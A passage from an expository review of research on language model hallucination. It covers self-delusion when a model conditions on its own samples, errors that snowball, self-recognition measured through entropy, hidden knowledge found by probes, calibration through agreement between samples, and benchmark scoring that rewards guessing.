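If the training documents were records of many coins with evenly spread biases, this predictor would model them perfectly. Its samples would have the same mix as the real records, some mostly yes and others mostly no. A predictor that ignored its own draws and stayed at one half would write only records of fair coins. Updating on its own draws is therefore the right way to produce a consistent document. But a run that settled at 90% is not evidence about any actual coin, and a second run would probably settle somewhere else.

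The less evidence a predictor starts with, the further its runs can drift from its initial prediction. An urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour represents a predictor with a lot of evidence, and about 95% of its runs settle within ten percentage points of one half. By this reasoning, the details a language model invents should distort its later predictions most on subjects its training text barely covered.

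### Acting on knowledge one doesn't have

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) formalizes the problem for models that act as well as write. In its example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize.

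If this model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although it will find a frog half the time. It treats its own choice as though an informed expert had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Let $\theta$ be the location of the prize, $a$ the box opened and $o$ what the box turned out to contain. The two ways of updating are

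$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The first is ordinary conditioning, which is correct when the expert chose the box. The second treats the choice as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, and leaves out the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ because a random choice does not depend on $\theta$. The model can still learn from the box's contents.

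The delusion does no harm if the prompt already reveals where the prize is. It also does no harm if the model writes the outcome as well as the choice, since "box 1, prize" is what the expert's records look like. The failure appears only when the outcome comes from outside the model, as when a person checks a chatbot's answer.

Leaving out that factor everywhere would not solve the problem. Ortega and colleagues point out that the right calculation depends on what causes what. If the choice of box determined where the prize was, the model would be correct to predict a prize in the box it chose. Fiction works this way. Once the detective is described as left-handed, that is true in the story, and the rest of the story should be consistent with it. A model that discounted all its own statements would write incoherent stories.

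### How writing can help a model recall facts

nostalgebraist allows for an exception in a footnote, which mentions written reasoning and models that "remind themselves" of things they know but sometimes fail to use. Sampled text can't contain more information about the world than the weights and the prompt do, but it can make that information easier to use. Writing out a long multiplication tells you nothing new about the two numbers, yet it gets you the product.

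The same seems to happen with plain facts. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models that can answer with or without written reasoning, mostly on simple questions that need no intermediate steps. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and got the right one.

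To test whether such lists help, the researchers extracted the facts from each piece of reasoning, removed statements that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. It answered correctly more often than when given meaningless filler of similar length. But some of the benefit of reasoning came from length alone. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, compared with 20.6% without reasoning, and 55.4% on another, compared with 45.7%. The network computes something at every token, even a meaningless one, and can use the results when it processes later tokens.

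Reasoning helps mainly with facts that a model has already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of facts that models had encoded but failed to recall directly, compared with 5% to 15% of facts they had not encoded.

The benefit depends on the recalled facts being true. Gekhman and colleagues used a web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. When all the facts were correct, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time on the first set of questions and 71.1% on the second. When at least one was false, the figures were 26.4% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, so the researchers also compared pieces of reasoning about the same question. The gap remained but looked much smaller. Part of the remaining gap may be noise, since some of the accuracy figures rest on as few as ten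 answers, and such noise flattens the fitted line they used as evidence.

### Snowballing

If a model builds on its own inventions, it should sometimes make claims that it would reject in another context. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, looked for such claims with three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4, OpenAI's models at the time, nearly always said "Yes" or "No" first and explained afterwards, although the answer takes several steps to work out.

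When the answer was wrong, the explanation had to be wrong too. For example, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime and factored it as 13 × 745. Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false claim in a new conversation, for instance whether 9677 is divisible by 13. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. They call the effect hallucination snowballing. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

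The recognition rates may be somewhat too high. Rejecting a false claim always meant answering no, so a model that tended to say no would also have scored well. The questions also pushed the models to answer in their first word, before any reasoning. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", both models answered all the senator questions correctly and got at most 10% of the prime number questions and 30% of the flight questions wrong. In about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors, though, the reasoning contained a false claim that the model could reject when asked about it separately. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference.

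These models are now outdated, and few current chatbots would commit to an answer to such a problem in the first word of their response. Later experiments tested the same idea in other ways.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If a user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, a model would typically correct it. If the statement stood in the model's own reply, the model might simply end the reply there. Tsui measures the difference with a "blind spot":

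$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error, but 28% of the time after its own, would have a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without written reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

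Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, so the models could correct most of these errors. Tsui traces the problem to the demonstrations used in post-training. In five common collections, the median number of correcting words, such as "wait" or "however", was zero per answer, compared with 30 and 170 in two collections written by reasoning models. Further training on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that models rarely correct themselves because polished expert text rarely contains corrections.

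The comparison changes more than the apparent author, as Tsui acknowledges. An error in the user's message comes before a fresh reply, while an error in the model's reply has to be corrected partway through that reply, which may be harder whoever made the error. The inserted errors were also not the model's own. When Tsui showed models errors they had actually made, presented as a user's text, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. GPT-4's 87% came from questions designed to produce false claims that are easy to check, so it is little evidence of how common such claims are among ordinary mistakes.

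### Evidence from newer models

Newer chatbots also repeat themselves across a conversation. *HalluHard* (2026), a test with several rounds of questions, counted how many false references from a model's first answer came back in later ones:

| Model | False references in first answers | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 299 | 5.4% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 20.5% |
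| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, chat model | 331 | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning model | 433 | 3.7% |

Most false references did not recur, and reasoning had no consistent effect. When one did recur, the model may not have relied on its earlier answer, because the same weights could produce the same false reference twice. Asking the later questions in new conversations, where the model can't see its earlier answer, would distinguish between the two explanations.

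In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) removed the model's earlier replies from real conversations to see what difference they made. In one conversation, a user asked for code to plot data with one method, then with another. The model carried over a setting from its earlier reply that was wrong for the new method, but it wrote correct code when that reply was removed. The researchers call this context pollution.

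When four models, including GPT-5.2, were given a one-sentence summary in place of each earlier reply, a GPT-5 judge often rated their answers as good as or better than those they gave with the full conversation. Removing the replies entirely lowered quality modestly. In the main experiment, a different model had usually written the earlier replies, because they came from recorded conversations. In a further test, the earlier replies were each model's own, and leaving them out often made little difference. The results show that old replies can distract a model, but they don't show that its own replies are worse for it than another model's.

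The strongest claim about newer models comes from *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), which checked successive factual claims in long answers from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest. Chakrabarti concludes that errors snowball faster in larger models and that "bigger language models are less reliable".

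The ratio exaggerates the trend. After a supported claim, the smallest model made an unsupported one 74% of the time and the largest 29%. Since no risk can exceed 100%, the smallest model's ratio couldn't have been higher than 1.35. The ratios imply that the risks after an unsupported claim were about 80% and 50%, so the largest model made fewer errors in both situations. On one set of long answers, Chakrabarti's estimates imply that a 32-billion model deteriorated more than the 0.6-billion model but was far more accurate throughout. Its error rate rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end, while the smaller model's rose from 63% to about 72%.

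A series of errors also doesn't prove that the earlier ones caused the later ones, since some parts of a subject are harder than others. To test for causation, Chakrabarti altered the models' next-token probabilities at risky points, which reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. But the alteration used the probabilities of a stronger model, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge. The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues is better evidence that old mistakes cause new ones, because they wrote the earlier errors into the conversation themselves.

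### Do models recognise their own text?

Chat markup separates the assistant's replies from the user's messages but doesn't show who wrote them. A model might still recognise its own text from the content. G. and Lindsey looked for signs of this in the entropy of next-token distributions.

Post-trained models reportedly have three to four times lower entropy on their own text than on other text. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web pages. But a chat reply differs from a web page in style, subject and markup, and may be more predictable regardless of who wrote it.

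In a fairer test, five post-trained models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, then read their own and each other's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. This can't be because one model wrote more predictable text, since all five would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The entropy gap between a model's own answers and the others' was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. This gap measures recognition better than the ratio of three to four, which also reflects the kind of text.

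The base version of Llama showed no such gap when it read the same answers. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the "own" answers came from the post-trained version. G. and Lindsey have better evidence from OLMo 3 with 32 billion parameters, where the model at each stage of training read text it had written itself:

| After training on | Text shown as the assistant's reply | Text shown as a user's message or without markup |
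|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only (base model) | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Demonstrations | Lower entropy on own text | Higher entropy on own text |
| Preferences | Lower | Lower |
| Rewards | Slightly larger gap | Larger gap |

The first two stages of post-training use text that the model didn't write during that training. A model can therefore start responding differently to its own text without being trained on it, which surprised the researchers.

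The effect also appeared outside the default assistant character. When all five models wrote as pirates or as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. When Llama wrote as one character and read as another, its entropy was higher than when the two matched. Its entropy was lowest when it both wrote and read as the default assistant.

### The role of surprise

A possible cause is that a model's own text surprises it less. The surprise $S$ of a token is its log loss, which under plain sampling averages out to the entropy $H$. To see how surprise affects the next prediction, G. and Lindsey kept a context fixed, added different tokens to it, and measured how much the entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

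$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta$$

Suppose the entropy is 2 nats and the next token has a probability of 5%, a surprise of 3 nats. If $a$ were 0.2 and $\beta$ zero, the entropy would rise by 10%, to 2.2 nats. The sensitivity $a$ was similar in the base and post-trained models. But $\beta$ was near zero for web text and strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The researchers measured chats at the start of a reply, so the drop may be typical of openings and not of chats in general.

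The network also contains a signal of surprise. G. and Lindsey averaged the network's internal activity over tokens with similar surprise, then pushed the activity towards one of these averages while the model was running. Pushing towards high surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low surprise lowered it. The network also represents this entropy, but pushing that signal across a range of 0.93 nats changed the output's entropy by only about 0.05 nats. So the surprise signal helps determine the entropy of the prediction, while the entropy signal seems to be mostly a by-product.

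A model's plans also affect how it continues from earlier words. When asked to "think of a food", the post-trained Llama chose the same few foods far more often than the base model did. When the researchers began its reply with a different food, its entropy over the rest of the reply was higher than when the question had asked for that food. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction at one point, but its plotted results and conclusion agree on this one.) In the base model, entropy was lower when the researchers began the reply with the food.

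### Asking the model directly

G. and Lindsey also told Llama that researchers might have written the start of its reply, and later asked whether they had. For five of their eight topics, short inserted openings reliably led it to say yes. Its answer depended on comparing the reply with the question. After the reply was complete, the researchers replaced the network's stored record of a vague question with its record of a question that asked for the inserted topic, and the model stopped reporting an insertion. Replacing only the surprise and entropy signals had no effect, so the model's answer relies on a different mechanism from the change in entropy.

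Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9% to 35% of inserted passages that contradicted its usual preferences. It never mistook an unaltered passage for an inserted one. In other settings, the results varied greatly and depended partly on leftover formatting tags.

### What recognition might mean

G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a move from simulation to "enaction". A simulator, in Janus's sense, predicts a character from the outside. An enacting model would treat the character's words as its own actions, and have reason to plan them and keep its randomness low.

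A simpler explanation doesn't require the model to have a notion of self. Post-training makes the model very confident about text in the assistant's style. Its own replies then contain few tokens to which it assigns low probability, and this lowers the entropy of its predictions further. Another model's replies contain more such tokens, which raises it. G. and Lindsey suggest such a cascade, but say they don't know how a model determines whether a text is its own. Style, the character's habits and a stored plan could all contribute. Most of their detailed experiments used one model from 2024 and simple questions.

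Neither reading implies that a model discounts its own inventions. In terms of the two boxes, discounting would mean leaving out the factor that treats the model's choice as an expert's. Low entropy shows only that the model continues its own text with confidence, and it could be just as confident after a false claim as after a true one. To test whether a model discounts its inventions, researchers could take false claims it made unprompted, insert the same claims into replies that another model wrote, and compare how often the first model's later answers go wrong in each case.

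## Do a model's samples show what it knows?

GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when researchers asked about them in a new conversation, so a false statement in a sample doesn't prove that a model lacks the right information. Researchers can look for a fact in a model in several ways besides reading one sample, but these methods often give different results, partly because researchers use "knowledge" to mean at least four things.

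### One question, four measures

Suppose someone asks a model where Ada Venn, an invented painter, was born, and the right answer is York. The table shows each answer's probability under plain sampling and its score from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is correct.

| Answer | Probability | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds (wrong) | 60% | 0.20 |
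| York (right) | 25% | 0.40 |
| Hull (wrong) | 10% | 0.15 |
| Bath (wrong) | 5% | 0.05 |

Whether the model "knows" Venn's birthplace depends on the measure:

- Judged by the answer it gives most often, it doesn't, because that answer is Leeds.
- Judged by the probability it gives to the stated answer "York", it knows a little. Ten plain samples would include York at least once 94% of the time.
- Judged by whether its probabilities rank the right answer above wrong ones, it gets two comparisons out of three right.
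- Judged by what the probe can read from its activations, it does know, because York has the highest score.

Even the last verdict calls for caution, because a score of 0.40 would mean "probably wrong" if the probe had to judge York alone. None of the measures shows where the information came from. The model may have read about Venn, or may associate her surname with Yorkshire. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises earlier research on both outputs and activations for rarely checking what the model saw in training.

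### Answers that rank first but never appear

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, based a definition of knowledge on ranking. For a question with a set $A$ of right answers, including paraphrases, and a set $W$ of plausible wrong ones, knowledge is the share of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

$$K=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(a,w)\text{ with }S(a)>S(w)}{|A|\times|W|}$$

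The score $S$ can be anything computed from the model. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, while internal scores can also use the activity inside the network. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external one.

The researchers tested post-trained versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model about 1,700 questions about who someone married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. For each question they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1, added the right answer if it was missing, and had another language model grade every answer.

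One study compared a probe with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked to check it. In one question, Gemma had to name the company that produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe's score |
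|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

"Volvo Buses" didn't appear once in 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it first by a wide margin.

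Averaged over the three models, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external score. For example, if the external score ranked half of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. Ranking answers by asking the model to check them always worked better than ranking them by the probability of generating them, so some of the knowledge that doesn't show up in these models' answers can be found without a probe.

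For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one in 9% of all questions. In 7.2% of all questions, the probe did this and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

This limits what repeated sampling can achieve. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and taking the most common of the 1,000 answers raised this to 22.0%. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score gave 23.7%, and would have given 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

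### Does the probe find knowledge or add it?

Researchers train a probe on answers marked right or wrong, so the probe might learn something that the model doesn't contain. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test. A linear classifier trained on some people's marriages can't learn from them whom someone else married, so any such fact must come from the model's activations.

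They also trained the probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, and they paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model produced at a temperature of 2. If they had taken right answers from easy questions and wrong answers from hard ones, the probe might have learned to detect the model's confidence instead of which answer was right. They didn't test how much this precaution mattered.

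The probe could still have learned what right answers generally look like. Every right answer in its training set matched the wording in a public database exactly, while the wrong ones were high-temperature samples. When the researchers added a missing right answer to the test, they also took it from the database, unlike the wrong answers. The probe might therefore have scored a name higher because of its database-style wording, regardless of whether it was correct. Adding wrong names from the same database would test this.

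Other researchers have raised similar doubts. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites one study that traced much of the reported accuracy of probes to superficial patterns in the questions, and another that found that predictors trained on the past answers of several models did about as well as predictors made for one model. Patterns in the questions can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because all the candidates there answer the same question, but patterns in the answers might. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that, on new kinds of data, ten features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did.

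Their main experiment shows that a model can seem ignorant because its cut-off between "yes" and "no" is in the wrong place. They asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of them did, but the model said yes every time. A probe gave a valid conclusion a higher score than an invalid one 96% of the time. The model's own score for "yes" was always higher than its score for "no", but the gap was larger for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked conclusions hardly better than the model's own scores did.

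Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is present in the output probabilities. That fits their logic task, but a misplaced cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on how the answers are ranked, and raising every answer's score by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the three models in *Inside-Out* have some hidden knowledge. How much they have is less certain, and the models date from 2024.

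### When the first token is the obstacle

A model may fail to give an answer it has stored because it starts its reply with the wrong word. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this on 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They started each reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue by greedy decoding. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. The share was 40% to 50% for all but the three weakest models, so it stayed about the same even as larger models made fewer errors. Starting the reply with a random token instead lowered accuracy.

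The right token also gives away part of the answer. If a question asks who wrote a play and the reply has to begin with "Shake", even someone who has never heard of the play might guess Shakespeare. To separate recognition from this kind of help, the researchers compared right beginnings with wrong ones of the same answer type to which the model assigned the same probability. The models continued the right beginnings more confidently. When they wrote out their reasoning first, they could also solve most of the questions that they had otherwise needed the hint to get right.

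The hint worked best when the right token was already a strong candidate. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors where that token had ranked second to fifth, and under a third where it had ranked below the first thousand. But when Sok and colleagues searched over possible first characters without using the right answer, accuracy improved little, because the models usually ranked their own wrong beginnings above the right ones. So someone who already knows the answer can use the hint to show that a model has stored it, but the hint doesn't give other users a reliable way to get it out.

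### Why generating is at least as hard as judging

Other wrong answers occur because the model never learned the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

They explain such errors by turning a language model into a classifier. The classifier has to sort texts into valid ones and errors. Half of its test consists of valid text from the training distribution, and the other half is drawn evenly from a set $E$ of plausible errors. It accepts a text if the language model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $V$ is the set of valid texts, then

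$$\text{rate of generated errors}\;\ge\;2\times\text{rate of misclassification}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's samples that lie above the threshold and the share of training text that does.

The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake, which are accepting errors and rejecting valid texts. Each error it accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as large. When it rejects valid texts, some of the training text falls below the threshold. If $\delta$ is small, the model must put about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid texts can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this probability, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$,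 so the rest must belong to errors.

Suppose the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the model gives all 365 dates the same probability. Each date's probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all, including the right one, and is wrong on half of its test. The formula then gives an error rate of at least $1-1/364$, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, but if the training text always states a date, that model's $\delta$ would be 1 and the formula would guarantee no minimum error rate.

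Ordinary training tends to keep $\delta$ small. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the log loss as one scales the probabilities of all texts above the threshold up or down together. If the slope weren't close to zero, this simple change would lower the loss, and training would probably have made it already.

The inequality implies that a model must generate errors if its probabilities separate valid texts from invalid ones poorly. A model can still generate errors when its probabilities, or a probe, separate them well, so the theorem is compatible with hidden knowledge.

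### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many facts a model has never seen, one can count the facts it has seen exactly once. If many of the birthdays in a collection occur only once, the next birthday someone asks about is probably missing from it. Alan Turing devised this estimate. For facts with no pattern to learn from, it leads to a bound that holds with 99% probability:

$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{\min|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

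Here $s$ is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\min|E_c|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates per person and $s=20\%$, the error rate is at least 18%, minus $\delta$. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 90 percentage points, so the bound is useless. The errors in the bound come from facts absent from the training data, since a model can memorise facts that appear there once.

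The result extends the earlier proof by Kalai and Vempala to questions and to "I don't know" answers. Kalai and colleagues disagree with several writers who have argued that such errors are inevitable in any language model. They argue that a system could answer from a fixed list and otherwise say "I don't know". It would make no errors but would be badly calibrated.

They also acknowledge several simplifications. The theory counts a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout, and it ignores questions whose meaning depends on something the user hasn't said. The bound for facts seen once assumes each fact can be written in only one way. They expect real training text, which contains mistakes, to produce higher error rates.

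More seriously, the bound covers facts missing from the training text, but many errors concern facts the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues (2026), cited by Sok and colleagues, found that failures to recall facts limit the factual accuracy of leading models more than failures to store them do. If that is right, counting rare facts explains only some of the errors in current systems.

### Why tests reward guessing

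Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests give no credit for it. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave none and one gave partial credit. When "I don't know" earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average. Developers who choose models by these scores will favour models that guess.

The researchers propose that each question should include a confidence threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the expected score for answering is −1 with an 80% chance of being right and +0.5 with a 95% chance.

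The arithmetic shows that current scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in deployed models results from that scoring. Measuring this would require an experiment that trains similar models under current scoring and under a rule that doesn't reward guessing.

### When does agreement between samples measure confidence?

DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays suggest that it was guessing. A reader might have trusted the answer more if the model had given the same date every time. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested when such trust is justified. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. A model's confidence was the share of samples in the largest group. If the model was well calibrated, the largest group would be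 right on, for example, 70% of the questions where it contained 70% of the samples.

Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics. Size made little difference to calibration. A small model was right less often than a large one, but its answers also varied more from sample to sample.

Log loss gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer in a set of questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. If all other answers count as one group, the loss is 1.00 bits per question. Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut it to 0.97 bits, so training should produce this change if it is easy to learn. But the model writes one token at a time, so it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token according to how likely each final answer is. It can do this only if it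 can predict its own answer before it starts writing.

That is plausible for a capital city but not for a long calculation. When base models wrote out their reasoning on maths problems, they became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but its share of the samples was much lower than its accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues checked the explanation by training small additions to Qwen2.5 models to predict the distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where the predictions were good, the models were also well calibrated.

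### What post-training and temperature do to agreement

Many post-trained models were overconfident in the same tests. In one family based on Mistral, the base model and a version trained on demonstrations were better calibrated than a version also trained on preferences with DPO. This fits the difference in objectives, because rewarding preferred answers can push the probability of one answer close to 1 without making it right more often. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, also show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after.

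Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. Suppose a model has two possible answers to a question, each a single token, and gives the more likely one 60% of the time. Suppose also that the more likely answer is right for 60% of such questions. At a temperature of 0.5 that answer appears in 69% of samples, and at 0.25 in 84%, but it is still right only 60% of the time. Anyone using agreement to measure confidence should therefore draw plain samples. They should also draw enough of them, since with 50 samples the estimate of a true 70% share will typically be 6 or 7 points too high or too low.

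Calibration describes accuracy over a whole set of questions, so a well-calibrated model can still get individual answers wrong. When 90% of its samples agree on an answer, about one such answer in ten will be wrong. If the training text repeats a popular error, the samples will agree on that too.

### Asking for a confidence rating

A user could instead ask the model how sure it is. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on their factual questions with several numerical scales, but the ratings did poorly. The probability the model gave to the token for "correct" worked much better. A model's output probabilities can therefore contain usable information about its accuracy even when its stated ratings reflect that information badly, much as a model can describe a distribution that it can't sample from.

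Post-training can make a model's probabilities less reliable as measures of confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised the calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Adding chat markup raised the error by another 2.7%.

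The entropy of the next-token distribution at the start of the answer is a signal that takes less compute, since it needs only one run. In all 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, wrong answers were more likely when this entropy was higher. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one had the higher entropy 60% to 85% of the time, depending on the model and the test. This makes entropy useful for deciding which answers to check, but not reliable enough to determine whether a particular answer is right.

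### What a wrong, right or missing answer implies

A wrong sample is weak evidence that a model lacks a fact. The model in the York example gives a wrong answer 75% of the time, although the right answer, York, is its second choice. If many plain samples are wrong in different ways, the model is more likely to be guessing. If they all give the same wrong answer, the model may have learned an error, or it may have stored the right answer but still give another a higher probability. Asking the model to check the right answer, or letting it reason before it answers, helps to distinguish these cases.

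A correct sample is stronger evidence that a model knows a fact when the answer is harder to guess. Suppose a model has stored half of the facts in a test and gives those correctly 90% of the time. For the other half, it picks among the possible answers with equal probability. If it answers a yes-or-no question correctly, there is a 64% chance that it has stored the fact. For a birthday, with 365 options, the chance is 99.7%. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model will give it again, since a single sample can produce an answer that has only a 5% probability.

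If an answer never appears in 1,000 plain samples, its probability is very likely below about 0.3%, because an answer with that probability would be missing from only 5% of such sets. This bound applies only to the prompt and sampling method used. A different question, a supplied first token or a few lines of reasoning could make the same answer likely. The answer's absence is also weak evidence about whether the network has stored the fact, as the "Volvo Buses" example shows. Sampling alone therefore can't rule out that a model might reveal a dangerous or private fact.
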